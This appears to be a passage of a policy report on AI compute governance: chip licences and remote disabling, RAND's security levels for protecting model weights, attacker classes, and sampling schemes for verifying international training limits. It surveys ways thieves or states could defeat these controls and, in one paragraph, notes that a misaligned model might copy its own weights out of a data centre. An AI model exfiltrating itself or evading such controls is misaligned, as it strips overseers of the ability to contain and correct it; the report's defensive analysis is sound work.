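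Customer-installed software also helps limit the openings for other attackers. Nvidia first presented Fleet Intelligence as an optional program that could not change a chip's settings, and TechSpot reports that Nvidia has no way to disable a chip through it. The Action Fund supports its case by quoting Nvidia's statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but it leaves out the word "optional", which began Nvidia's sentence. The omission matters because some foreign neoclouds will have to use the tool.

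The technical part of the reply still holds. A cloud company can still read the program's code, limit its access to the rest of the server and remove it, though the company may lose its supply of chips if it does remove it. A licence check that the owner could remove would be useless. Some supporters compare chip controls to the iPhone, which its owner can locate and disable remotely after a theft. With a chip licence, the regulator rather than the owner would decide whether to disable the chip, so the comparison doesn't support licensing.

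Open designs, like the one planned for flexHEG, let outsiders look for flaws before criminals exploit them. If a location program runs on the server, publishing its code may be enough for an owner to see what it collects. Publishing the code is less reassuring for firmware on a proprietary chip because auditors may struggle to confirm that the firmware works as intended, as Petrie and Aarne note. A published design also cannot prevent somebody from stealing a key or shutting down a licence server.

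### Requiring several signatures

Petrie and Aarne propose that flexHEG accept an update only if enough parties named in advance approve it. Suppose five organisations each hold a key, an update needs signatures from any three, and each organisation has a 1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that an attacker gets at least three keys that year is about one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for a single signer.

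Making the five signers independent is the difficult part. If they all keep their keys in the same model of device, one flaw could expose every key. The signers also need different loyalties. Clipper's two agencies belonged to the same government, so splitting the keys between them would not have reassured a foreign customer. Petrie and Aarne add that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. This makes the scheme adaptable, but an attacker who obtained enough signatures once could permanently exclude the honest signers.

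Requiring several signatures works well for a command that switches chips off, because an attacker with too few keys can't issue it. It works less well for expiring licences, which a regulator needs in case an owner disconnects the chips. Chips with expiring licences stop when signatures are missing, so requiring more signatures makes a mass shutdown easier, because an attacker has to block fewer signers. The table shows this for five signers.

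| Signatures required for a licence | Keys an attacker must steal to forge licences | Signers an attacker must silence to stop all licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If a licence needs signatures from k of n signers, an attacker can block all licences by preventing n − k + 1 signers from signing. A government among the signers could do the same by persuading enough of the others to refuse. No choice of k gives strong protection against both forgery and shutdown, although adding more independent signers helps with both. A location check avoids the problem because a missing signature doesn't stop the chip.

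### Limiting how fast chips can stop

A rate limit would cap the number of chips that could stop in a day, giving owners time to react. A server could apply the limit to its shutdown commands, but an attacker who controlled the server or held its keys could bypass the limit. A single chip can't enforce it either, since it has no record of how many others have stopped.

Spreading out licence expiry dates can slow the shutdown of chips after an attacker knocks out the server that issues the licences. With 90-day licences renewed 30 days early, no chips would stop for a month, and then about 1.1% would stop each day. With weekly licences renewed three days early, the first chips would stop after three days and the last within ten.

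Longer licences protect honest owners, but a chip can't detect why its licences have stopped arriving, so they give a government that seizes the chips the same extra time. In Petrie's 2025 design, where the allowance resets when the power fails, an attacker could avoid the delay that longer licences create by attacking the licence server and the electricity supply together.

### What honest owners give up

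A feature meant to bind a hostile owner has to withstand attempts to remove it, so an honest owner can't remove it either, even when it is faulty or under attack. For example, the rollback protection that licensing relies on would also stop a hospital's cloud provider from going back to last month's firmware after a bad update. The provider would have to wait for the manufacturer to release a fix.

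Putting the feature deep inside the chip has a similar drawback. Petrie and Aarne expect that spreading flexHEG components throughout an accelerator would make them harder for an attacker to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit. They suggest using separate blocks with published designs, which would restore some ability to inspect the feature but not the ability to switch it off. A flaw in the circuits might be impossible to patch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that older chips could keep such weaknesses after they were fixed in newer models, adding to the work of security teams that already struggle with outdated products.

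Outsiders could also exploit a tamper response. If unusual temperatures can trigger it, someone who broke into a data centre's cooling system might be able to make the accelerators destroy themselves. Designers could make the sensors less sensitive, but this might also help an owner trying to open the enclosure.

Reserving the strongest features for the least trusted buyers would only partly solve the problem, because a smuggled chip is usually first sold to an apparently honest customer. A disable function has to be on the chip before anyone knows where the chip will end up. Many honest owners would therefore face the risk of attack so that a regulator could stop a small number of diverted chips.

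Whether this is worthwhile can be written as another inequality. The disable function does more good than harm when

s × B > r × (1 − s) × H

Here s is the share of chips that smugglers divert, B is the benefit of stopping one diverted chip, r is the chance that an attacker disables the honest owners' chips during their working lives, and H is the loss per honest chip. If smugglers divert 1% of the chips and B equals H, r has to be below about 1%. If B is ten times H, r can be as high as about 10%.

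Nobody has a good estimate of r for a system that doesn't exist yet. Athens and Salt Typhoon suggest that it would not be negligible, since intelligence services have broken into similar systems when the target was valuable enough. Huizenga's amendment leaves new vulnerabilities to its later assessment of tougher mechanisms. For a location check, H is mostly the harm from leaked records, which is much smaller than the loss of a working data centre. A government could therefore reasonably require location checks while r remains uncertain, but it would need much better evidence before requiring a disable function on every exported chip.

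## Protecting model weights from theft

Most of the protections described so far work better when the attacker must alter many chips. An owner trying to escape a licence may have to alter thousands, but someone stealing a company's AI model only needs to copy its weights once.

In the cost inequality V·N > F + c·N + p·L, N is therefore 1, and theft pays when

V > F + c + p·L

The defender can no longer rely on the cost per device, c, because the thief pays it only once. Random inspections don't help much either, because they may reveal the theft but nobody can take the copy back. A thief who fails can also try again, so repetition favours the thief here, although it helps inspectors who sample chips from a large fleet. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the thief has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts.

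Stealing a model can save an attacker a large training cost. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. An OC4 operation, which is routine for a leading intelligence service, costs up to $10 million. At $10 million, it would break even with training a similar model if it had a 13% chance of stealing GPT-4 or a 5% chance of stealing Gemini Ultra. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than to train one, so theft should appeal most to a state that export controls have left short of chips.

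Many of a model's safeguards are also in the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief could strip out these safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

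### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights. They range from stolen passwords and unpatched software to bribery, eavesdropping and armed break-ins. For nearly all of them, RAND found evidence that someone had successfully used the method against a real target. It also estimated each attacker class's chance of success on a five-step scale. The table shows six of the vectors for three of the five classes. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about, and an air-gapped network has no connection to the outside world.

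| Attack vector | OC2: one professional | OC3: crime syndicate or insider | OC5: a leading state's top priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software that lacks updates | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using a zero-day | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing or recruiting staff | Up to 20% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Reaching an air-gapped network | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Getting a spy hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Over 80% |
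| Breaking through physical hardware security | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% |

A company that trusts its staff can probably ignore bribery if the most capable attacker it faces is a lone professional, but not if a crime syndicate is targeting it. An ordinary hiring process usually keeps out a syndicate's agent but usually fails against a state that has made the company a top priority. Updating software promptly helps against all of these attackers.

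Each percentage is the chance that an attack takes the thief one step closer to the weights, not the chance that the thief gets them. For most attack vectors, the assumed victim is an average technology company with basic security. If a theft needs three steps and each has a 70% chance of success, the theft succeeds about a third of the time, although a thief who fails at one step can often look for another route.

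The scores are also expert judgements. RAND asked its experts for scores, showed them the provisional results and held workshops where they could debate them. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND calls the outcome a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, and it overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when there were known cases of it. RAND's text lists eight vectors as out of reach for the three lower classes of attacker but feasible for one or both of the upper two, while the published scores give nine.

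### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

RAND placed each security measure in the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers had more than a minimal chance of carrying out the attack that the measure guards against. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of standard good practice, such as multifactor authentication, guarded data centres and regular updates. The higher levels interfere much more with people's work.

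| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Weights stay on dedicated machines, and staff reach them only through restricted software; two independent layers of defence | Researchers can't copy a model to their own computers and need a colleague's approval for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors; four layers | Staff wait for reviews, leave unauthorised devices outside and sometimes face integrity tests |
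| SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, hardware only from extremely reliable sources; eight layers | Nobody may plug in an outside device, even to fix a critical fault |

The number of layers matters a great deal if they are independent. A thief with an even chance of getting past each layer would get past two of them 25% of the time, four 6% of the time and eight 0.4% of the time. But one trusted employee might get past several layers at once, and a thief who finds an extra copy of the weights on a forgotten server bypasses all of them.

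Limiting how fast a machine can send data slows theft because a frontier model's weights can take up terabytes. A thief could send 2 TB over a 1 Gbit/s connection in about four and a half hours, but a limit of 1 Mbit/s would stretch this to six months while still letting the machine send text to roughly 600 users at once. However, a large public service might need a thousand such machines, and a thief who controlled all of them could send a different thousandth of the file from each, which would again take about four and a half hours.

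RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number was cut to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

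In 2024, the experts did agree overwhelmingly on confidential computing, which keeps the weights inside a trusted execution environment while the model runs. Researchers have since shown how cheaply someone with physical access to a server can defeat the existing versions, so at SL4 this protection still depends on keeping thieves out of the building.

### Two designs for SL5

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". Since then two groups have worked out what it might involve.

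The more ambitious attempt is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force. It is meant to enable AI companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed, though this doesn't commit their companies to the standard.

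Under the draft, developers would work on a network with no outside connection. Within this network, small "weight enclaves" would hold the models that need protection. Every program in an enclave would need testing and a signature before it could run, so a researcher couldn't just try out a few lines of code on the model. Experiments that the AI writes would run outside the enclaves. The rooms would have no wireless devices and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times, and everyone else would need an escort. Shielded racks would weaken stray radio signals by a factor of ten billion.

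Each enclave would occupy a single site and limit how much data could leave it. Staff would have to carry anything larger out on encrypted disks. The limit could rule out training one model across several sites, because even low-communication methods exchange updates about every 20 minutes. The draft suggests exchanging disks once a day instead, but this is speculative. A state that splits a training run across sites to hide it from inspectors may therefore have to accept weaker protection against spies.

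RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has the narrower aim of protecting a finished model while it answers questions. The design divides the data centre into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the critical components behave as specified. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and very restricted physical access, so RAND recommends such centres mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

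RAND says organisations can build these centres today with proven technology. This is compatible with its 2024 verdict because that verdict covered a company that trains models, experiments on them and sells access over the internet, and the new design leaves out most of those activities. RAND still recommends detailed design work and prototypes, so "today" means that work could begin, not that a tested data centre exists.

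### Secrets that people carry

A company that secures its weights can still lose the knowledge used to produce them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the 2024 method to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 these insights halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that stole two years of progress could therefore train an equally good model with roughly an eighth of the computing.

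An insight may fit into a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so limits on outgoing data can't stop it from leaking. Employees can also give it away by accident, for example in a conference talk. The experts in the study rated leaks through people and weak procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the part of the secret they need. At the lower levels, this resembles the need-to-know rules many companies already have. The top two levels could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. These measures would hurt research more than the equivalent rules for weights, because researchers make progress partly by telling each other what worked.

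A company can choose a different level for each asset, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. That could be sensible if the likely thief has few chips, since a stolen insight has limited use to someone without enough chips to train a model. It is riskier against a state with its own large data centres.

### Which attackers Anthropic excluded

In her May 2025 conference talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. She stressed that this was her own guess, because companies don't publish such ratings. They do sometimes publish which attackers they try to stop.

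*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the ASL-3 security standard from Anthropic's policy as it stood before the company rewrote it in February 2026. Anthropic promised to evaluate whether its measures made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included activist hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. The standard covered state-sponsored programmes only if they used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", which excluded a state that designed a new attack specifically for Anthropic.

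This list closely resembles RAND's description of OC3, so the promise amounted to something like SL3. That was a reasonable goal against OC3 attackers, but the same measures could easily fail against a state's top-priority operation. RAND gives such an operation more than an 80% chance of bribing someone, getting a spy hired or using a zero-day at a company with average protection. Very few attackers are that capable, so "most attackers" remained accurate, but those few may also be the ones who want the weights most.

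The exclusion also depended on the attacker's method. The same intelligence agency would be in scope if it sent a standard phishing email to thousands of companies, but out of scope if it wrote one for a particular Anthropic engineer. The quoted list included employees, but an employee working for a foreign government is also part of a targeted state operation, so it is unclear from the list whether that employee would be in scope.

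In its policy, Anthropic acknowledged this limit and said it expected to need protection against state-level theft later, especially if its models began to speed up AI research dramatically. The evaluation instead criticized the lack of measurable security targets. It gave Anthropic only 10% on a criterion that requires such a target at each risk threshold, because the company described roughly how much effort it would devote to security but did not quantify the level of security it aimed to achieve.

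### Partners, suppliers and insiders

RAND's scores are for a thief who has to get into the building. When a company lets a partner run its model, the partner's staff can reach the machines as part of their job, so the 40–60% chance of success for an attack that does this doesn't apply to them. If the data centre is abroad, the host government may also be able to enter with a court order or a few police officers. RAND's scores for armed break-ins and military takeovers are little help in judging that case.

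The SL5 draft would depend less on the building's physical security by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the accelerator. Current chips can't fully do this. Thiergart and colleagues note that even Nvidia's Blackwell still relies partly on the server's main processor. RAND suggested in 2024 that engineers develop something like the tamper-resistant boxes that banks use to store cryptographic keys, but with an interface built for AI. *AI Security Priorities* proposes similar hardware for places where a trusted execution environment isn't secure enough.

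A supplier can have access to the chip before it arrives. RAND estimates that even an OC2 attacker has a 20–40% chance of compromising a service or piece of equipment that the target company uses, and that an OC3 attacker has a 60–80% chance. The SL5 draft asks companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. This would probably catch a flaw shared by the whole batch, but a thief may need only one altered chip. If a company tests 100 chips out of 10,000, it has a 1% chance of picking that one.

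Some of the weakest points are outside the company. The breach of LastPass, which makes a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

The draft's main protection against a dishonest employee is to require two people for any sensitive operation on the weights. The employee then has to recruit or deceive a second person, who may report the attempt. Background checks are weaker because a private employer can consult only the sources the law allows. The draft copies much of the form that the US government uses for security clearances, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that companies may need the government's help.

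### How AI tools change the attacker classes

RAND marked seven of the 38 attack vectors as likely to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five attacks specific to AI systems. Finding zero-days, or previously unknown software flaws, was not among them. A year later, Thiergart reported that somebody had used OpenAI's o3 to find one in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. Models have become much more capable since.

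Finding a flaw is easier than using it to steal something. But if AI help gave an OC2 attacker (one person with $10,000) the zero-day skill of an OC3 attacker (ten professionals with $1 million), the chance of success in RAND's table would rise from 20–40% to 60–80%.

Defenders can use the same tools and fix the flaws they find. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from CNAS, gives a reason why the attacker might still gain more. The most powerful models are expensive to run, so a defender may not afford to apply them to everything it owns, whereas an attacker can concentrate on one part. If a thorough AI search costs $10,000 per program and a company relies on 5,000 programs, the company would have to spend $50 million to check them all, while an OC2 attacker could spend its entire budget on checking one. The company can narrow this gap by running less software near the weights, which is what the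 SL5 draft's enclaves are for.

AI helps much less with other attacks. A lone hacker with an excellent model still has no agent inside the company, no legal cover and no access to a telephone network's cables. A state has built up these advantages over decades, and they will probably outlast its lead in finding software flaws.

The classes can still be used despite this change because RAND defined them by comparison. An OC3 operation is one "comparable to" the work of ten experienced professionals, whoever or whatever carries it out. But staff and budget are now a less reliable guide to an attacker's class. A developer that claims to resist OC2 attackers should say which year's OC2 attacker it means. RAND's scores for digital attacks are more than two years old and are probably too low for the lower classes.

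The ranking doesn't cover a thief without staff or money, such as a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend). Thiergart and colleagues warn that such a model might try to copy its own weights out of the data centre, and they treat this as a form of insider threat. Many defences against spies would also help here, but the first version of the draft contains no measures specific to this problem.

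### Starting before SL5 is possible

There are good reasons to doubt that a working AI company can reach SL5. Some of RAND's experts believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, while others thought that SL3 would be enough against everyone. Thiergart, who wants companies to try, listed practical obstacles in her talk: American security clearances take too long for the industry, many of its best engineers are not US citizens, government-style compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much, and few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert.

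Two technical problems in the SL5 draft also remain open. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. It is unclear whether any long-distance connection between sites can withstand an attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

The argument for starting now is that the preparations take a long time. A chip maker has to include security features before it finalises a design, so a company that asks for them only once the danger is obvious will wait years for the next generation of chips. Shielding buildings and vetting staff also take time. In 2024, RAND similarly recommended that a company that needs to reach several security levels within a few years start the slowest measures for the higher levels while it is still working on the lower ones.

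Security that stops only some attacks would still be useful. If better security cut the chance that a single state operation succeeds from 50% to 10%, the chance of at least one theft in five attempts would fall from 97% to 41%. That is poor protection for a secret that has to last for decades, but much more useful for a model that will be out of date in two years, especially if each attempt takes the attacker several months.

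So the objection counts strongly against promising SL5 for a whole company soon, but only weakly against ordering the right chips and designing the right buildings. However, the Task Force's plan to prepare now and activate later has a gap, because a state can act before the activation date. It can copy today's models under today's security, and it can place an employee who will already be trusted when the stricter rules begin.

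## Verification when a state is the attacker

A state that steals model weights has to get into someone else's building, but when states agree to limit their own AI work, foreign inspectors have to get into buildings that the suspected state controls.

### What a government controls

A national regulator can obtain a warrant, question employees and impose fines when it suspects a company of wrongdoing. Foreign inspectors have no such powers over a government. The government decides when they enter and who accompanies them. It can also prosecute employees who talk to the inspectors and order several companies to contribute to a forbidden project.

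A state can also interfere with the equipment that inspectors rely on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers cases in which the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the user work together against the inspectors. Many of the security experts interviewed for the paper said this differed from the threats they usually plan for. A bank that distrusts its cloud company can still trust the chip maker, but a foreign inspector may have nobody in the supply chain to trust.

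The threat model in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes states that spend billions of dollars on defeating verification in secret. RAND's most capable class of attacker has at most $1 billion for an operation, so a mechanism that withstood that class might still be too weak against these states.

### Detection, warning and delay

Verification can deter a state from cheating in secret by making discovery likely, but a state that breaks the agreement openly will end the inspections. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, so other governments would at least be warned that something was wrong. They could then impose sanctions, stop selling the state chips, drop their own limits or attack its data centres. Expiring licences or strong enclosures might also slow the state down.

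How much warning other states get depends on how many chips the agreement lets the state keep. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 100,000 chips would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A million chips would take only three days, if the state could use them all efficiently. Nuclear negotiators call the equivalent period breakout time, and the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to make it at least a year. A treaty that allowed each side a million unrestricted chips for ordinary work would give the other side very little warning, however good the inspections were.

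### How many chips inspectors must test

Inspectors can't examine a million chips, so they have to take a random sample. The earlier formula for their chance of finding an altered chip assumed that they always recognise tampering. If they recognise it with probability r, the formula becomes

p = 1 − (1 − r × q)^k

where q is again the share of altered chips and k the number inspected. To reach 95%, inspectors need about 3 / (r × q) chips.

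| Share of fleet altered | Altered chips that inspectors recognise | Chance of finding one in 300 | Chips needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 95% | 300 |
| 1% | Half | 78% | 600 |
| 0.1% | All | 26% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | Half | 14% | 6,000 |

The size of the fleet affects q, though it doesn't appear in the formula. A state that needs 10,000 altered chips for a forbidden project has to alter 1% of a fleet of one million but only 0.1% of a fleet of ten million, so larger fleets need larger samples.

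A 26% chance of discovery might still deter a state, because the deterrence condition p × C > G is met if the state would lose about four times as much from discovery as it hopes to gain.

The rows for inspectors who recognise half of the altered chips are optimistic because they treat each miss as independent of the others. But a state would probably use the same method on all its chips, and inspectors may not know that method. If there is an even chance that they know it, the chance of discovery can't exceed 50%, even if they test every chip.

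### A worked scheme for catching a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied this kind of sampling to training rules. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The scheme has four steps:

1. At random times, a chip's firmware copies the part of the model in its memory and records a hash, a short fingerprint of that copy.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
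3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for tampering.
4. The owner supplies a transcript that explains each fingerprint. Inspectors re-run parts of it on computers that both sides trust, to check that it is genuine.

Shavit assumes a covert adversary, possibly helped by government hackers. A training run leaves fingerprints on many chips, so finding them on one chip can expose the whole run. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access could falsify a chip's remote reports. The scheme relies on inspectors finding the damage that most physical attacks leave. That assumption now looks less safe because the Battering RAM attack on server processors reportedly left no trace.

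Shavit estimated that inspectors would have to test about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations, anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its end. If each inspector tested 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the roughly 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes that the world has ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That was a projection in 2023, but Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that the world now has roughly that much computing power.

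Each inspector would test about four chips per working day, which seems fast if every chip needs a careful search for tampering. Raising the threshold would reduce the work, because a run 13 times as large requires only about one-thirteenth as many tests. False alarms are another problem. If one test in a thousand wrongly suggested tampering, 232,000 tests a year would produce 232 false accusations against governments. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous results in stages, from asking for an explanation to temporarily pausing the data centre.

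A government could also spread the run over several companies. If one company with 100,000 chips uses 10,000 of them for the run, 29 tests at that company have a 95% chance of finding a chip that took part. If ten such companies contribute 1,000 chips each, 29 tests at one company have only a 25% chance. Shavit proposes treating all the companies as one large owner and sampling from the combined fleet.

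### What a random sample requires

Inspectors need a complete list of chips with serial numbers, and they must choose which chips to inspect in a way that the state can't predict. The state must not have time to replace an altered chip after learning which ones were chosen. If the state can't present a chosen chip, that has to count against the state, because otherwise it could report every altered chip as lost or broken.

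Shavit suggests removing the storage drives and moving the chosen chips to a neutral site, so that foreign inspectors need not enter a sensitive data centre. This protects secrets better than a visit, but the state could swap the chips on the way, so someone the inspectors trust would have to watch them throughout.

The scheme would also have to exempt some chips from monitoring, because the kinds of chips used for training also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish these jobs from training. A state could use the exempt chips for a forbidden training run.

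### Chips that are not on the list

Random sampling of declared chips cannot find undeclared ones. If a state declares a million chips and hides 50,000 more, inspectors could test every declared chip and find nothing wrong. Similarly, before 1991 Iraq worked secretly on enriching uranium while IAEA inspectors kept confirming that its declared material was in place.

Finding hidden chips takes other methods. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, which would reveal whether large numbers had gone missing. Satellite and thermal images can help find suspicious buildings, but not an underwater data centre or a training run split across many small sites. Inspectors could also check a data centre's construction for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to find because full records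 of them may not exist.

A state will choose whichever kind of cheating inspectors are least likely to notice. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that declared chips did no other large-scale work, and that there are no large undeclared clusters. If inspectors caught 95% of violations in each of the first three tasks but only 20% of hidden clusters, a sensible state would hide a cluster and face a 20% risk of being caught.

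### Why neither side accepts the other's chips

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, American inspectors wouldn't want to rely on a meter inside a Chinese chip, because the Chinese government could have told the designer to make it undercount. The Chinese government, which summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20 chip, wouldn't want its data centres to depend on American firmware either.

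The inspected state worries that a verification device will leak models or shut down chips, while the inspecting state worries that it will overlook violations. Even a chip's published speed is open to doubt. If a million chips secretly ran 20% faster than their specification, their owner would have the equivalent of 200,000 extra, uncounted chips.

As with flexHEG, both sides could check an open design for flaws and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Baker and colleagues describe how a laboratory could scan a chip by stripping it layer by layer and imaging each layer with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. If the state had altered 0.1% of its accelerators, the laboratory would have to destroy about 3,000 of them, worth $90 million at $30,000 each, to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. Reliable methods for matching a scan to a design also need more research.

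Joint manufacture would let both sides watch production, so a substitution would need more accomplices. A person with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing chip's design has to pass several rounds of approval, so many employees would normally learn of it. A government could waive the approvals but would still have to keep those employees quiet.

States can agree more easily on a small monitoring device than on a whole accelerator. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest attaching separate devices, such as power meters or taps that record data passing between chips. Both sides could examine the devices' simple designs, and they could replace a faulty device without replacing the accelerator. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

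Separate devices reveal less, however. A tap on a link that carries 100 GB per second would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. Tapping the much faster links between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced hardware.

### How a state could plant a flaw

A state that helps to make a verification device has several opportunities to weaken it.

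| Stage | What the state could do | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint design | Propose a weakness that looks like an honest mistake | Expert review, mathematical proofs, hired attackers |
| Manufacture | Produce circuits that differ from the agreed design | Taking apart random samples |
| Firmware | Include a hidden way to stop the logging | Reading the stored firmware directly, since altered firmware can lie about itself |
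| Assembly | Divert accelerators before anyone attaches the device | Counting parts at every step |

Petrie and Aarne point out that diversion during assembly would be harder if the manufacturer put the governance processor on the same chip as the accelerator.

A flaw in the joint design is the hardest to find by inspection. Every device contains it and matches the published drawings, so a sample of any size would pass. Mathematical proofs can rule out some flaws in a small, simple processor, but they are difficult to apply to a complicated one.

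The state that plants such a flaw also takes a risk. If both sides use the same device, a rival that discovers the flaw could keep quiet and use it to cheat as well. This gives each side some reason to want a design without hidden flaws, but a state confident in its own hackers may not be persuaded.

### What carries over from nuclear inspections

The IAEA's basic method is material accounting. A nuclear plant records the plutonium and uranium that enter and leave, inspectors check the records by measurement, and the books should balance:

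unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Measurement error limits how well nuclear material accounting can detect diversion. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

Chips have serial numbers, so they are easier to count than plutonium, but their use is harder to account for. Baker and colleagues propose estimating the chips' total work from measurements such as power draw, then checking that the declared jobs add up to that total. If the estimate were accurate to within 5%, a state with a million chips could hide the work of 50,000 of them. Those chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in a month, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4.

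Nuclear specialists have also worked on how an inspector can confirm that a container holds a real warhead without learning the warhead's design. One approach is an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation and shows only a green or red light. Britain and Norway jointly built a prototype. To build trust in such devices, the parties can make several identical ones and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

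The AI equivalent would be a small computer cluster in a guarded building. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers, and the inspected state would control the walls, the cables and anything people took out of the building. Tests could run on secret models while only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", left the building. Human auditors could investigate more flexibly than fixed tests, but they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues mention an idea from Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* to physically isolate volunteer auditors.

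AI is in one way an easier case than nuclear technology. Belfield notes that each controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

The parallel with nuclear verification fails in other ways. Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors can find it at borders, and Ansari points out that chips give off no such signal. Swabs from a nuclear plant can reveal particles of enriched uranium long after the work has stopped, but a chip that trained a forbidden model looks like any other unless its firmware kept a log. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given AI capability. A state can also copy a finished model without using up any material.

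Political conditions differ too, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires IAEA inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have to bind the most powerful states, or it would leave out most of the chips. The START treaties are a closer precedent because Russia let American inspectors make random checks of its missiles in exchange for knowing that the United States kept to the same limits. Verification was easier under START, though, because an inspector can count missiles by looking at them.

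### Different attackers, different verdicts

| Study | Assumed attacker | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Covert company or government, with state hackers | An inspectorate the size of the IAEA could catch the largest runs, if researchers solve several open problems |
| Baker and colleagues | State determined to hide violations, with help from its chip industry | States could eventually verify compliance, but they could probably get around today's technical methods |
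| Ansari | State with specialised laboratories and influence over the supply chain | Inspectors can visit sites now, but the strongest treaty mechanisms may be six to eight years away, or more |

Harack and colleagues are harder to place in the table because they leave it to governments to decide how much certainty is enough.

The verdicts are closer than they first appear. Shavit described a design that might work after more research, and Baker and colleagues later found many of the same problems still unsolved. All three studies focus mainly on detecting violations, which suits a state that cheats in secret. None claims that inspections could stop a state that had openly left the agreement.

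Ansari's rating of physical inspection as "currently deployable" fits visits to cooperative data centres, which inspectors can make today, much better than inspections that could expose a lying government. Ansari cites a proposed scale for AI audits whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests and constant monitoring for deception. The scale's creators do not consider that level feasible yet.

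### State-proof hardware or several imperfect checks

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues for state-proof hardware on the grounds that it could enforce rules where deterrence fails, including against powerful states that can resist punishment. This argument is strong when the state may act openly.

Baker and colleagues propose combining six kinds of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a violation, at least one would do so about 95% of the time. The system could therefore work even if each kind of evidence were quite weak or one device had a flaw.

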